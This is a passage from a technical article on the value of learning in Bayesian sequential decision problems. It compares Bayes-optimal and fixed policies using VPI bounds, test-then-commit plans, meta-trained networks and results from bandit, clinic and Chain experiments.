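The difference matters for their own quadratic cost. Suppose the ideal input is $\theta$ itself, the cost of each step is $(u-\theta)^2$, and there are two steps. In the second step the best input is $u=m$, and the expected cost is the remaining variance $P$. The future cost at the first step is therefore $P$, which does not satisfy the heat equation. If the mean and the variance are both 1 at the start, the certainty-equivalent input is 1, and the expected total cost is $1+0.5=1.5$. An input of 1.2 is slightly off the estimate but reduces the variance further, so the total falls to about 1.45. Certainty equivalence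 is therefore not optimal in the first step, although it is in the second, where information has no further use.

The loss can be larger in other problems. In *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty*, Cohen, Knochenhauer and Merkel (2023) simulated a simplified robot whose motion depends on an unknown constant. They compared three controllers: one that always uses the constant's prior mean, a certainty-equivalent one that uses its current mean, and an adaptive one that also accounts for how its inputs affect future information. The adaptive controller differed significantly from the certainty-equivalent one, which they attribute to a substantial learning effect.

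## Estimating what learning is worth before solving for it

The conditions for a tie cover only the clearest cases. In other cases, the direct way to find the value of learning is to solve for both the best fixed policy and the Bayes-optimal policy. Steimle did this for problems with two states, two actions, two environments and five steps. Even for these small problems, the Bayes-optimal calculation took 89 seconds on average and more than 19 minutes in the worst case.

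Two calculations that are faster than an exact solution can bound the value of learning. Solving each environment separately gives an upper limit, and evaluating one simple learning plan gives a lower limit. If the upper limit is negligible or the lower limit is large, the exact solution is unnecessary.

### Perfect information as a ceiling

The *value of perfect information* is what the agent would gain on average, over the best fixed policy, if somebody told it the environment before the first step:

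$$\text{VPI}=\sum_m b_0(m)\max_\pi V_m(\pi)\;-\;V_{b_0}(\text{best fixed}).$$

No learning policy can beat an agent that knows the environment from the start, so the value of learning is at most the VPI. The first term, the informed agent's average value, requires only ordinary planning in each environment. The second, the value of the best fixed policy, is NP-hard to compute, but any fixed policy can be used instead. A worse policy makes the difference larger, so the result is still a valid upper bound. Dimitrakakis bounds the Bayes-optimal value from above by the informed agent's average value and from below by the value of the policy from multi-MDP backward induction.

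In the running example, the informed agent earns $0.1\times T+0.9\times0.5T=0.55T$ and the best fixed policy earns $0.5T$, so the VPI is $0.05T$.

| Steps | VPI | Value of learning | Share of the VPI that learning captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 55% |
| 100 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 91% |

With nine steps, the agent would gain 0.45 from being told the environment and nothing from finding out for itself, so a high VPI doesn't show that learning is worthwhile. From nine steps on, the two columns differ by exactly 0.45, which is the expected loss from trying the untried action. The bad environment has probability 0.9, and in it a learning agent takes that action once and loses 0.5, while an informed agent never takes it. The expected loss stays the same at longer horizons while the VPI keeps growing, so the VPI becomes a good estimate of what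 learning is worth when there are many steps.

A small refinement uses the same calculations. Suppose the agent must take one action before it learns the environment. If $Q^*_m(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in environment $m$ and acting optimally afterwards, this agent can expect

$$\max_a\sum_m b_0(m)\,Q^*_m(s,a),$$

which is never more than the fully informed agent's average and never less than the Bayes-optimal value. With nine steps in the running example, it lowers the ceiling only from 0.45 to 0.40, because the information still arrives free after the first step. Dimitrakakis suggests that the "information relaxations" of Brown, Smith and Sun might give better limits. These let the agent see the answer but charge it a penalty for using it.

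*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses "value of information" differently, for the value of what the agent has already observed. It defines this as the optimal value given the agent's history minus the optimal value in the same physical state under the initial belief. In the running example, just after a test and with eight steps left, the optimal value under the initial belief is 4. It rises to 8 if the agent saw a reward of 1 and stays at 4 if it saw 0. The information is therefore worth 0.4 on average, which is exactly the expected reward the agent gave up by testing. Deciding whether to learn requires subtracting that loss, which the VPI leaves out.

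The estimated value of learning also depends on the baseline. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) cautions against measuring the value of information by comparing a policy that responds to observations with a plan fixed in advance. In most realistic settings, an agent that plans without foreseeing its own learning still observes the environment and updates its belief. On Steimle's two routes, for example, learning is worth 0.5 compared with the best fixed policy but nothing compared with replanning, which earns the maximum of 1. If the realistic alternative is a replanning agent, the second term of the formula should use that agent's value.

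### How high the ceiling is in applied problems

Demiray, Güneş and Örmeci (2020), in *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, calculated the VPI for a clinic that can give special care to only some of its patients with chronic diseases. They generated 200 possible environments around a central model and varied how far these could deviate from it. The table gives the VPI as a percentage of the best fixed policy's value.

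| Maximum deviation | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 2.14 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 5.62 | 7.09 | 5.81 | 5.17 |
| 0.5 | 12.44 | 16.36 | 17.66 | 16.92 |

Demiray and colleagues conclude that the VPI grows with both the deviation and the number of steps. Their numbers support the claim about deviation, but the horizon has no steady effect on the VPI as a percentage, which falls from 10 steps onwards at a deviation of 0.25. This is expected, because a percentage removes the growth that comes from collecting rewards for longer. The percentage also doesn't show whether the agent has time to learn. In the running example, the VPI is 10% of the best fixed value at every horizon, but learning is worthless at nine steps and captures 91% of the VPI at a hundred.

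Part of the clinic's VPI also comes from a looser constraint, which has little to do with choosing better treatments. The fixed policy must respect the limit on special care in all 200 environments at once, while the informed clinic must respect it only in the one it faces.

*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* includes one test problem where learning could add little and another where its potential value is unclear. On inventory, an informed agent would have earned only about 3% more than the fixed policy (332 against 323), so elaborate learning algorithms had little to offer, although the Thompson-sampling method gained 4 of the 9 available points. On HIV treatment, an informed agent would have earned 26% more (53 against 42), but none of the history-dependent methods gained any of those 11 points, which leaves open whether learning could have. According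 to the paper, the informed agent's return may be a loose upper bound.

### When beliefs hardly move

An agent whose belief never strays far from the prior has little reason to change its plan. Dimitrakakis turned this idea into a theorem. Measure the distance between two beliefs by adding up the absolute differences in the probabilities they give to each environment. The distance is 0 if the beliefs are the same and 2 if they have no environment in common. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and that no belief the agent can reach is further than $\varepsilon$ from the prior. The fixed policy $\pi$ from multi-MDP backward induction then satisfies

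$$V_{b_0}(\text{Bayes-optimal})-V_{b_0}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Since $\pi$ is fixed, the value of learning obeys the same limit.

The proof bounds the error the procedure makes by weighting the environments by the prior at every step, where an optimal agent would use its current belief. The return from any step onwards lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so using a belief that is off by $\varepsilon$ changes the average by at most $\varepsilon\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This error can occur at every step, and summing the discounted errors gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

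With $r_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.04 out of a possible return of 2. But the bound loosens quickly as $\gamma$ increases. No policy can earn more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon < 1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$, this requires the belief to move by less than 0.05 over the agent's whole life.

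In the running example, observing a reward of 1 raises the probability of the good environment from 10% to 100% and lowers that of the bad one from 90% to 0%, so the belief moves a distance of 1.8. With $\gamma=0.95$, the theorem gives an upper bound of 720 on the value of learning. The true value is 0.55, and the largest possible return is 20.

The theorem's limit can be uninformative even when the prior is much firmer. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 0.5 per step and an action that pays 1 with an unknown probability, for which the prior is Beta(100,100). This is the belief of an agent that started out almost completely ignorant and has seen about 200 outcomes. One more outcome moves this belief by about 0.056, so at $\gamma=0.95$ the limit is above 22 and again excludes nothing. The VPI is far more informative, because it shows that an agent that knew the probability would gain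 only about 0.014 per step on average, or 0.28 in total.

The condition also covers every later belief. If the agent can repeat an informative observation without limit, its belief eventually approaches certainty, however weak each observation is. The theorem therefore suits problems in which the agent can collect only a little evidence. For other problems, one can apply the theorem to the first $T$ steps and add at most $\gamma^T r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ for the rest, but this helps only if the belief changes slowly relative to the discounting.

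The theorem shows that learning can't be worth much when beliefs barely change. Learning can also be worth nothing when beliefs change a lot, as in the nine-step example, where a test makes the belief certain without any gain.

### Test for a while, then commit

Neither limit accounts for the time needed to gather evidence. The simplest way to include it is to calculate the value of a plan that tries the uncertain option $n$ times, then chooses whichever option looks better and keeps it to the end. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as this plan, so if the plan beats the best fixed policy, the difference is a lower limit on the value of learning. In the running example, the plan with $n=1$ is Bayes-optimal with nine or more steps, because one try reveals everything.

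*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) applies this calculation to noisy evidence. It studies the "nature versus nurture" question of when an animal or artificial agent should learn a behaviour and when evolution or training should build it in. The agent lives for $T$ steps and has two arms. The known arm always gives a reward of 0. The unknown arm has a mean reward $\mu$, drawn once per lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each pull of that arm gives $\mu$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. $\sigma_p$ controls how much environments differ, and $\sigma_l$ controls how many pulls it takes to tell them apart. The best fixed policy always chooses the known arm and receives 0.

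Each test earns −1 on average, so $n$ tests cost $n$. If $\bar r$ is the average reward in the tests, the agent's estimate of $\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{-1/\sigma_p^2+n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+n/\sigma_l^2},$$

which weights the prior mean and the observed mean by their precision. Before the tests, $\hat\mu$ is itself uncertain. Since beliefs average to the present belief, its mean is −1. Its variance is the amount by which the tests reduce the variance of $\mu$:

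$$s^2=\sigma_p^2-\frac{\sigma_p^2\sigma_l^2}{n\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2}=\sigma_p^2\cdot\frac{n\sigma_p^2}{n\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2}.$$

After the tests, the agent keeps the unknown arm if $\hat\mu>0$ and returns to the known arm otherwise. It can therefore expect the average of $\max(\hat\mu,0)$ at each remaining step. For a normal variable with mean −1 and standard deviation $s$, this is $s\varphi(1/s)-\Phi(-1/s)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability. The whole plan is worth

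$$-n+(T-n)\big[s\,\varphi(1/s)-\Phi(-1/s)\big].$$

Lange and Sprekeler computed the payoff by numerical integration, but the closed form makes it easy to try different values. The table uses $T=100$ and $\sigma_p=1$.

| Tests | $\sigma_l=1$ | $\sigma_l=1.5$ | $\sigma_l=2$ | $\sigma_l=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.49 | −0.22 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 0.17 | −1.04 | −2.00 |
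| 3 | 2.17 | 0.18 | −1.25 | −3.00 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.11 | −1.59 | −4.00 |

With $\sigma_l=1$, the best plan tests twice and gains about 2.3. With $\sigma_l=10$, every test loses 1, because a few readings that noisy almost never make the unknown arm look good. More tests don't help either, because perfect knowledge of $\mu$ is worth only 0.083 per step, or 8.3 over the whole lifetime, and nine or more tests lose more than that.

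The VPI is 8.3 in all four columns because an informed agent doesn't need readings. We therefore can't tell from the VPI alone whether learning would help or the evidence is too noisy to use.

Lange and Sprekeler give two reasons for not learning, and the VPI reflects only the first, which is that the environments hardly differ. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.3, the unknown arm is better than the known one in about four lifetimes in 10,000, and the VPI over 100 steps is only 0.003. The second reason, which depends on the lifetime, is that the environments differ but the agent can't find out soon enough which one it is in. With $\sigma_l=1$, a single test breaks even at a lifetime of about 41 steps. With ten times as much noise, the agent needs a hundred times as many tests for the same precision, and the break-even lifetime for such plans rises to about 4,080 steps.

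### The cost of deciding the number of tests in advance

Lange and Sprekeler describe the best $n$ as the optimal exploration strategy, but it is optimal only among plans that fix $n$ beforehand. The Bayes-optimal policy is a sequential stopping rule. After every reward, it pulls the unknown arm again if the estimate is above a threshold that changes with the time left, and otherwise returns to the known arm for good.

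This flexibility can decide whether learning is worthwhile at all. In the column for $\sigma_l=2$, every plan with a fixed number of tests loses. The agent can instead test once and return to the known arm unless the first reward is above 0.3, which happens in about 28% of lifetimes. If it is, the agent tests three more times and then commits. This plan gains about 0.6 on average, whereas the fixed plan with four tests loses 1.59. The flexible plan does better because it runs the last three tests only when the arm looks promising.

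A positive payoff for some $n$ thus proves that learning has value, but learning can still have value when the payoff is negative for every $n$. The region in which learning is worthwhile according to Lange and Sprekeler's formula is smaller than the true one. When no fixed number of tests has a positive payoff but the VPI is well above zero, a plan that can stop early is worth trying before giving up on learning.

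A further difficulty outside bandits is that the lower limit requires the value of the best fixed policy. A heuristic may produce a worse fixed policy, and comparing a learning plan with that one would credit learning with gains that a better fixed policy could also achieve.

### Estimating by training a network

When no formula is available, another way to estimate the Bayes-optimal value is to train a neural network with memory on many environments drawn from the prior. This training, called *meta-learning*, optimizes the network's average return over the draws, which is its prior-expected value. The trained weights stay fixed during a lifetime, so the network adapts only through its memory.

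*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared such networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with 20 steps and known optimal solutions. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents'. In these bandits, a trained network's return is therefore a good estimate of the Bayes-optimal value.

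Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on their bandit over a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. At each step the network received its last action, its last reward and the time. They measured exploration by counting pulls of the unknown arm in test environments where $\mu$ was always −1. The networks reproduced both regimes. Some tried the unknown arm before settling on an arm, and others chose the known arm throughout, even in test environments where the unknown arm was better. The boundary between the regimes moved with the lifetime as the theory predicted.

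The results became less reliable near that boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights on a problem with $T=100$, just inside the region where learning was optimal. The networks split into two groups, one that never tried the unknown arm and one that explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

The column for $\sigma_l=1.5$ in the table suggests why a network may not learn to test. The payoff is 0 without tests, −0.22 with one test, and 0.18 with three. A network that never tests would have to pass through a worse policy to reach the better one, so gradual improvement may never get it there. The loss from getting stuck is small when the two strategies are nearly tied. But a trained network that ignores evidence doesn't show that the evidence is worthless, and one training run is not enough to estimate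 the value of learning near a boundary.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) notes that language-model agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often learn a fixed policy and struggle to explore new tasks. Training them across a distribution of tasks instead encourages them to gather information in a first attempt and use it in a second.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) measured how much a network gains from evidence when an environment lasts for different lengths of time. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on three-armed bandits and on Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. After each episode, there was a fixed probability that a new environment would replace the old one. The table gives the average reward, scaled so that random behaviour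 scores 0 and an agent that knows the environment scores 1.

| Mean number of episodes per environment | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

If the three arms have the same prior, choosing at random is as good as any fixed policy. The bandit scores are then the share of the VPI that learning captures, and they rise with the time available, as in the running example. When each environment lasts one episode, the agent has only one pull, so its score must be near zero.

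Rentschler and Roberts also varied the network's memory, with a mean of 30 episodes per environment. In the bandit, the score was 0.547 with a memory of 64 tokens and −0.052 with 32. Frozen Lake has longer episodes and needed more memory. Its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256. Cutting a network's memory gives a rough measure of what learning is worth, although training adds some noise, and in the bandit 256 tokens gave a higher score than 1,024.

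### Lifetime in a grid world

Lange and Sprekeler's second experiment tested the effect of lifetime when an agent must move around to gather evidence. The agent starts in a corner of a grid with three invisible rewards. A small reward is always in the same place, a medium one is in one of five places, and a large one is in one of eleven places further away. After collecting a reward, the agent returns to the start, and the rewards stay where they are until the end of its life. It can therefore search first and then take the shortest path to the best reward it has found.

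Networks trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward repeatedly without searching. Those trained with longer lifetimes first looked for the medium reward, and those with the longest looked for the large one. They switched back to the small reward near the end of life if they no longer had time to reach a better one.

Whether learning is worthwhile can thus change in stages, as each more distant reward becomes worth searching for. Agents also performed worse the more their lifetime in testing differed from the one in training. An estimate of the value of learning for one lifetime is a poor guide to its value for another, and an agent that doesn't know its lifetime should include that uncertainty in its prior.

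### Why random problems show little gain

By contrast, learning added little in Steimle's experiments. On 120 random problems with two states, two actions, two environments and two to five steps, the Bayes-optimal policy beat the best fixed policy by less than 0.1% on average and always by less than 2%.

Larger problems were too slow to solve exactly, so Steimle used the informed agent's average as an upper bound. Over 2,800 problems with at least four states, four actions, four environments and four steps, the best fixed policy was within 0.46% of this bound on average and 5.01% at worst. Learning could add no more than that gap. Steimle's conclusion that the benefits of an adaptive policy are "small at best" is right for these problems.

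The way Steimle generated the test problems largely explains the result. The rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1 and were the same in every environment, so the agent always knew each action's immediate reward. Only the transitions were uncertain. Steimle drew these at random too, which gave every action some chance of leading to every state. A wrong guess about the environment therefore did little lasting harm, and the horizons were mostly too short for small errors to add up.

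Few of these features carry over to problems with more structure. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, the environments differ in which arm is better, and the choice matters at every step. The ceiling was 26% in the HIV treatment problem and reached almost 18% in the clinic. In Steimle's own two-route example, learning doubles the return, but transition probabilities drawn independently at random will rarely produce a state like the one where the routes meet.

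## How the ordering changes in the actual environment

The value of learning is an average over all the environments the agent might be in, but the agent acts in only one of them. To compare a learning policy $\pi_L$ with a fixed policy $\pi_F$ in a particular environment $m$, define

$$D(m)=V_m(\pi_L)-V_m(\pi_F),$$

the learner's realized-environment value minus the fixed policy's. The learner earns more in $m$ if $D(m)$ is positive, and the fixed policy earns more if it is negative. The prior average of $D$ is the gap in prior-expected value:

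$$\sum_m b_0(m)\,D(m)=V_{b_0}(\pi_L)-V_{b_0}(\pi_F).$$

If $\pi_L$ is Bayes-optimal and $\pi_F$ is the best fixed policy, this average is the value of learning.

### Why a tie on average implies a reversal

Suppose $D$ averages zero but is nonzero with positive prior probability. Then each policy earns more than the other with positive prior probability.

To prove it, suppose the learner comes out ahead with probability zero, so that $D\le0$ with probability 1. Then $-D\ge0$ with probability 1, and its average is zero. If $-D$ were positive with positive probability, it would exceed some $\varepsilon>0$ with some probability $\delta>0$, and its average would be at least $\varepsilon\delta>0$. So $D=0$ with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that $D$ is nonzero with positive probability. The learner therefore comes out ahead with positive probability. Exchanging the two policies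 proves the same for the fixed policy.

The proof works for a list of environments and for a continuous prior, and it doesn't use the fact that one policy learns. It also says nothing about how often each policy wins. Since the average is zero,

$$\Pr(D>0)\;\mathbb E[D\mid D>0]=\Pr(D<0)\;\mathbb E[-D\mid D<0],$$

so the policy that wins less often must win by more.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, describe a problem where a learner and a fixed policy do equally well. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states, and a reward is equally likely to be at either end. Suppose the row has seven states and the aim is to reach the reward in as few steps as possible. A learner can walk right and turn back if it finds nothing, which takes 3 steps if the reward is on the right and 9 if it is on the left. A fixed policy can go left for three steps and then right for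 six, which takes 9 steps if the reward is on the right and 3 if it is on the left. Both take 6 steps on average, which is the best possible, and each is faster in one of the two environments.

In some ties, $D$ is zero in every environment, so there is no reversal. If one fixed policy is optimal in every environment, a learner cannot beat it in any of them, so a learner that ties with it on average must match it in each one. In the corridor with two doors, for example, both policies would take the sure reward of 0.1.

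When two policies have different averages, the one with the better average may still do worse in some environment, or it may do at least as well in all of them. On Steimle's two routes, the learner earns 1 in both environments, while a fixed policy earns 1 in one and 0 in the other, so the learner never does worse. A fixed policy can also dominate a learner. In the row of seven states, Thompson sampling makes a new guess at every step about which end holds the reward, so it wanders at random until it reaches an end. That takes 9 steps on average, and half the time it reaches the wrong end and has to walk 6 more. It therefore averages 12 steps in both environments, while the fixed policy takes at most 9 in either.

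### The running example by environment

In the running example the learner tests the untried action at the first step and the fixed policy stays safe throughout.

| Steps | Good environment: learner | Good environment: fixed | Bad environment: learner | Bad environment: fixed | Prior average of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.55 |

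Compared with the policy that never learns, the learner earns $0.5T$ more in the good environment and 0.5 less in the bad one. At nine steps, it earns 4.5 more with probability 0.1 and 0.5 less with probability 0.9. Weighted by probability, the gain and the loss are both 0.45, so the two policies have the same expected return.

The learner does better than the policy that never learns in the good environment and worse in the bad one, whether the horizon is 5 steps or 20. A longer horizon only increases its advantage in the good environment, which turns its average advantage from negative to positive.

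With 20 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy is to test, and it earns less than the fixed policy in 90% of draws from the prior. With five steps, the Bayes-optimal policy is to stay safe, and if the environment is good, it earns half of what the learner would. Dimitrakakis notes that a Bayes-optimal policy need not be optimal for the true MDP. In this example, it can even be the worse of two simple policies in the true MDP. The share of draws in which the Bayes-optimal policy earns less can be arbitrarily close to 100%. With 1,000 steps, testing is Bayes-optimal even if the good environment has a probability of only 0.2%, and the learner then earns less than the fixed policy in 99.8% of draws.

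This makes the prior average hard to estimate from a few sample environments. If an evaluator without the formula draws ten environments and compares the two policies over 20 steps in each, there is a 35% chance that all ten are bad and the learner loses every time. With 50 environments, the learner needs at least three good ones to have the higher average, and the evaluator would still rank the policies wrongly 11% of the time.

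### Three levels of evaluation

A reported result can be a prior-expected value, a realized-environment value or the total from a single run. A single run's total also depends on chance events inside the environment, which the realized-environment value averages out. In the running example, the two are always equal because the rewards in each environment are certain.

The two policies differ if the untried action's reward is noisy. Suppose that in the good environment the action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, while in the bad environment it still always gives 0. With 20 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy tests the action once. A reward of 1 proves the environment is good, so the agent keeps taking the action. After a reward of 0, the probability of the good environment falls from 10% to about 2%, too low to justify another test, so the agent takes the safe action for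 the remaining 19 steps.

| Level | Learner | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prior average | 10.04 | 10 |
| Good environment | 14.86 | 10 |
| Bad environment | 9.5 | 10 |
| Good environment, runs where the test pays 1 (80%) | 16.2 on average | 10 |
| Good environment, runs where the test pays 0 (20%) | 9.5 | 10 |

In the last row, the learner loses even though the environment favours it, because its single observation was misleading. It responded correctly to that observation by permanently abandoning a good action. Over all environments and runs, the learner beats the fixed policy only about 8% of the time but has the higher average.

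Some published experiments estimate an agent's average performance over the prior, while others measure its performance in a single environment. Guez and colleagues tested their tree search on an infinite grid in which each row and column has a hidden parameter, and the chance of a reward in a cell is the product of its row and column parameters. They drew 50 grids from the prior and ran the agent five times on each for 200 steps, which estimates the prior average. On each of their standard benchmarks, such as Double-loop, every run used the same environment. More runs make the result for that environment more precise, but they don't measure performance in the other environments the prior allows.

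The grid experiment also included an agent whose prior had the row and column parameters swapped. It collected less reward than the agent with the correct prior. Bayes-optimality would not have prevented this, because it guarantees the best average reward only under the agent's own prior, and the grids came from a different distribution.

### An environment that did not come from the prior

The agent's prior is often only a rough description of how its environment arose. Guez and colleagues tested this case with a data set of 8,124 mushrooms. The agent sees one mushroom at a time, described by 22 attributes such as colour and smell, and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and ignoring a mushroom gives 0. About 52% of the mushrooms are edible, so eating one at random gives an average reward of about −4.6.

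Under the agent's prior, mushrooms come in an unknown number of clusters, each with its own typical attributes and its own chance of being poisonous. The real data were not generated this way. Also under the prior, every mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous before any observations, so eating one has an expected value of −5. The best fixed policy is therefore never to eat, which earns 0 in every environment.

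A Bayes-adaptive agent with no initial data achieved a positive discounted return over 150 steps, averaged over 50 runs. Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse, although it improved a great deal when it was first given 5 or 15 labelled mushrooms. Learning therefore beat the best fixed policy in this environment, which the average over the prior did not guarantee. This is only one environment, and the result would have been reversed in a data set where the attributes carried no information about poison, because eating a mushroom would have given a negative reward on average and taught the agent nothing useful.

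In a simulated version of the task, the environments did come from the prior. The agent went through a series of subtasks, each with three arms that it could try or skip, and an arm gave an average reward of −0.8. One parameter controlled how many kinds of subtask there were. Guez and colleagues averaged the return separately for each of six values of this parameter, instead of over the whole prior or for a single environment. With few kinds, the agent could apply what it learned in one subtask to later ones, and its return was positive. With many kinds, little carried over, and its return was close to 0, the return from skipping everything. An agent that didn't know the parameter skipped more subtasks and had a slightly lower return than one that did. A single average over all values of the parameter would have hidden how much the benefit of learning depended on it.

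### One chain, ten thousand runs

The Chain experiment by Dimitrakakis shows that a ranking can also change within one environment. All 10,000 runs used the same true MDP, and each lasted 1,000 steps. The scores are averages of the reward the policies obtained in that MDP, not of the reward expected under a belief about it.

The comparison includes the replanning policy and a method that samples environments from the current belief. With one sample, the method is a form of Thompson sampling. With 8 or 16, it applies multi-MDP backward induction to the samples. The discounted score uses $\gamma=0.95$.

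| Policy | Mean total reward | 95% confidence interval of the mean | Middle 80% of runs | Mean discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 3287 | 3275–3299 | 2518–3842 | 26.64 |
| 1 sample | 3166 | 3159–3173 | 2748–3582 | 28.50 |
| 8 samples | 3358 | 3350–3366 | 2932–3800 | 29.65 |
| 16 samples | 3376 | 3368–3384 | 2946–3830 | 29.95 |

Replanning earned more total reward than single-sample planning (3287 to 3166) but less discounted reward (26.64 to 28.50). The confidence intervals for total reward are far apart, so chance does not explain that difference. With $\gamma=0.95$, the first 60 steps carry about 95% of the weight in discounted reward but make up only 6% of the steps in the total. Single-sample planning must therefore have been ahead early in the run and behind later. This fits the finding that it explores far too much, since an agent that keeps exploring after finding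 the large reward loses reward until the end of the run.

Replanning had a higher mean total than single-sample planning, but its totals varied more across runs. The worst tenth of replanning runs earned less than 2518, compared with less than 2748 for single-sample planning, and the best tenth earned more than 3842, compared with more than 3582. Many of replanning's bad runs came from settling into an inferior routine. With more samples, fewer than 1% of runs got stuck this way.

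Planning with 8 or 16 samples beat both replanning and single-sample planning on both scores. Which of those two comes out ahead depends on the score, and neither score is wrong. The policies were designed to maximise discounted reward, while total reward is the traditional measure for this task. Guez and colleagues also planned for discounted reward but reported undiscounted totals on their benchmarks to allow comparison with earlier work, and warned that this could put their own algorithm at a disadvantage.

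Dimitrakakis also quotes a total of 1754 on the same task for BEETLE, an algorithm by Poupart and colleagues that approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. That is little more than half of what replanning earned. In the tests by Poupart and colleagues, BEETLE beat replanning on the Chain task only when both started with a stronger prior. So the ranking can depend on the prior even in a fixed environment, because the prior determines how each agent interprets its first observations. We can't tell from these figures how close BEETLE comes to the Bayes-optimal policy, because a low score in one MDP doesn't show how well an algorithm does on average over its prior.

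### Where other designs beat the Bayes-optimal one

Approximation is no longer an issue if the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed exactly. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) computes it for a trial in which each new subject receives one of two treatments and the outcome, success or failure, is known immediately. Each treatment's unknown success rate has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The scores are also exact, because they are computed by backward recursion instead of simulation. Each score is a *shortfall*, the expected number of successes from always using the better treatment minus the expected number under the design.

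A fixed policy can only choose in advance who gets which treatment, and under this prior every such choice has the same value. With 3,000 subjects, a fixed policy averages 1,500 successes, and an agent that knows the better treatment averages 2,000. The Bayes-optimal design averages about 1,995, a shortfall of about 5, so learning adds about 495 successes on average. But a fixed policy that always uses the first treatment does better than the Bayes-optimal design in half of all environments, those where the first treatment is the better one. In these environments the fixed policy has no shortfall, while the Bayes-optimal design sometimes uses the other treatment.

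Jacko compares the Bayes-optimal design with other learning designs for four pairs of success rates. The table includes replanning, the *knowledge gradient* and a combined design. The knowledge gradient chooses as if, after the next observation, it had to give all remaining subjects the same treatment. The combined design uses whichever treatment has failed less often so far, then switches to replanning after $\sqrt{4T}$ subjects. The lowest shortfall in each row is in bold.

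| Success rates | Subjects | Bayes-optimal | Replanning | Knowledge gradient | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 60 | 2.02 | **1.84** | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 60 | 2.33 | 2.74 | **2.31** | 2.55 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 60 | **2.30** | 3.27 | 2.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 60 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.48 | **1.82** |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 1,200 | 4.16 | 6.98 | **2.89** | 6.29 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 1,200 | **4.92** | 36.2 | 11.1 | 7.26 |
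| 0.5 and 0.7 | 1,200 | **4.65** | 54.4 | 24.1 | 6.77 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 1,200 | **2.54** | 74.3 | 37.9 | 3.70 |

With 60 subjects, the Bayes-optimal design performs best for only one pair of success rates, and a different design beats it for each of the other three pairs. The margins are small, at most 0.18 successes. With 1,200 subjects, it is beaten only at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, where its shortfall is 4.16 and the knowledge gradient's is 2.89. At rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the knowledge gradient's shortfall is 37.9, about fifteen times that of the Bayes-optimal design.

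Replanning varies even more. An untried treatment has an estimated success rate of 0.5, so replanning stays with its first treatment as long as successes outnumber failures. At rates of 0.7 and 0.9, an agent that starts with the worse treatment has a 47% chance of never trying the better one, however long the trial. At 0.1 and 0.3, failures soon lower the estimate for either treatment and make the agent try the other. Each use of the worse treatment adds 0.2 successes to the shortfall on average. Between 600 and 1,200 subjects, the shortfall at the high rates rises from 37.2 to 74.3, so about 31% of these later subjects receive the worse treatment. At the low rates it rises from 4.66 to 6.98, so about 2% of them do.

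A rival that does better than the Bayes-optimal design at one pair of success rates must also do worse at others. Each design's expected number of successes is a polynomial in the two rates, so it changes smoothly, and a rival that does better at one pair also does better at all pairs close enough to it. These pairs have positive prior probability. But no rival can do better on average over the prior, so, as in the proof for ties, it must do worse with positive probability, and its average losses must at least equal its average gains.

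The four pairs are not a representative sample from the prior, because the two rates in each pair differ by 0.2, while under a uniform prior they differ by a third on average. Jacko also chose the length of the combined design's first stage after a small numerical study, which may have helped that design in these comparisons. The table is good evidence that the ordering changes from one environment to another, but counting wins in it is not a sound way to rank the designs.

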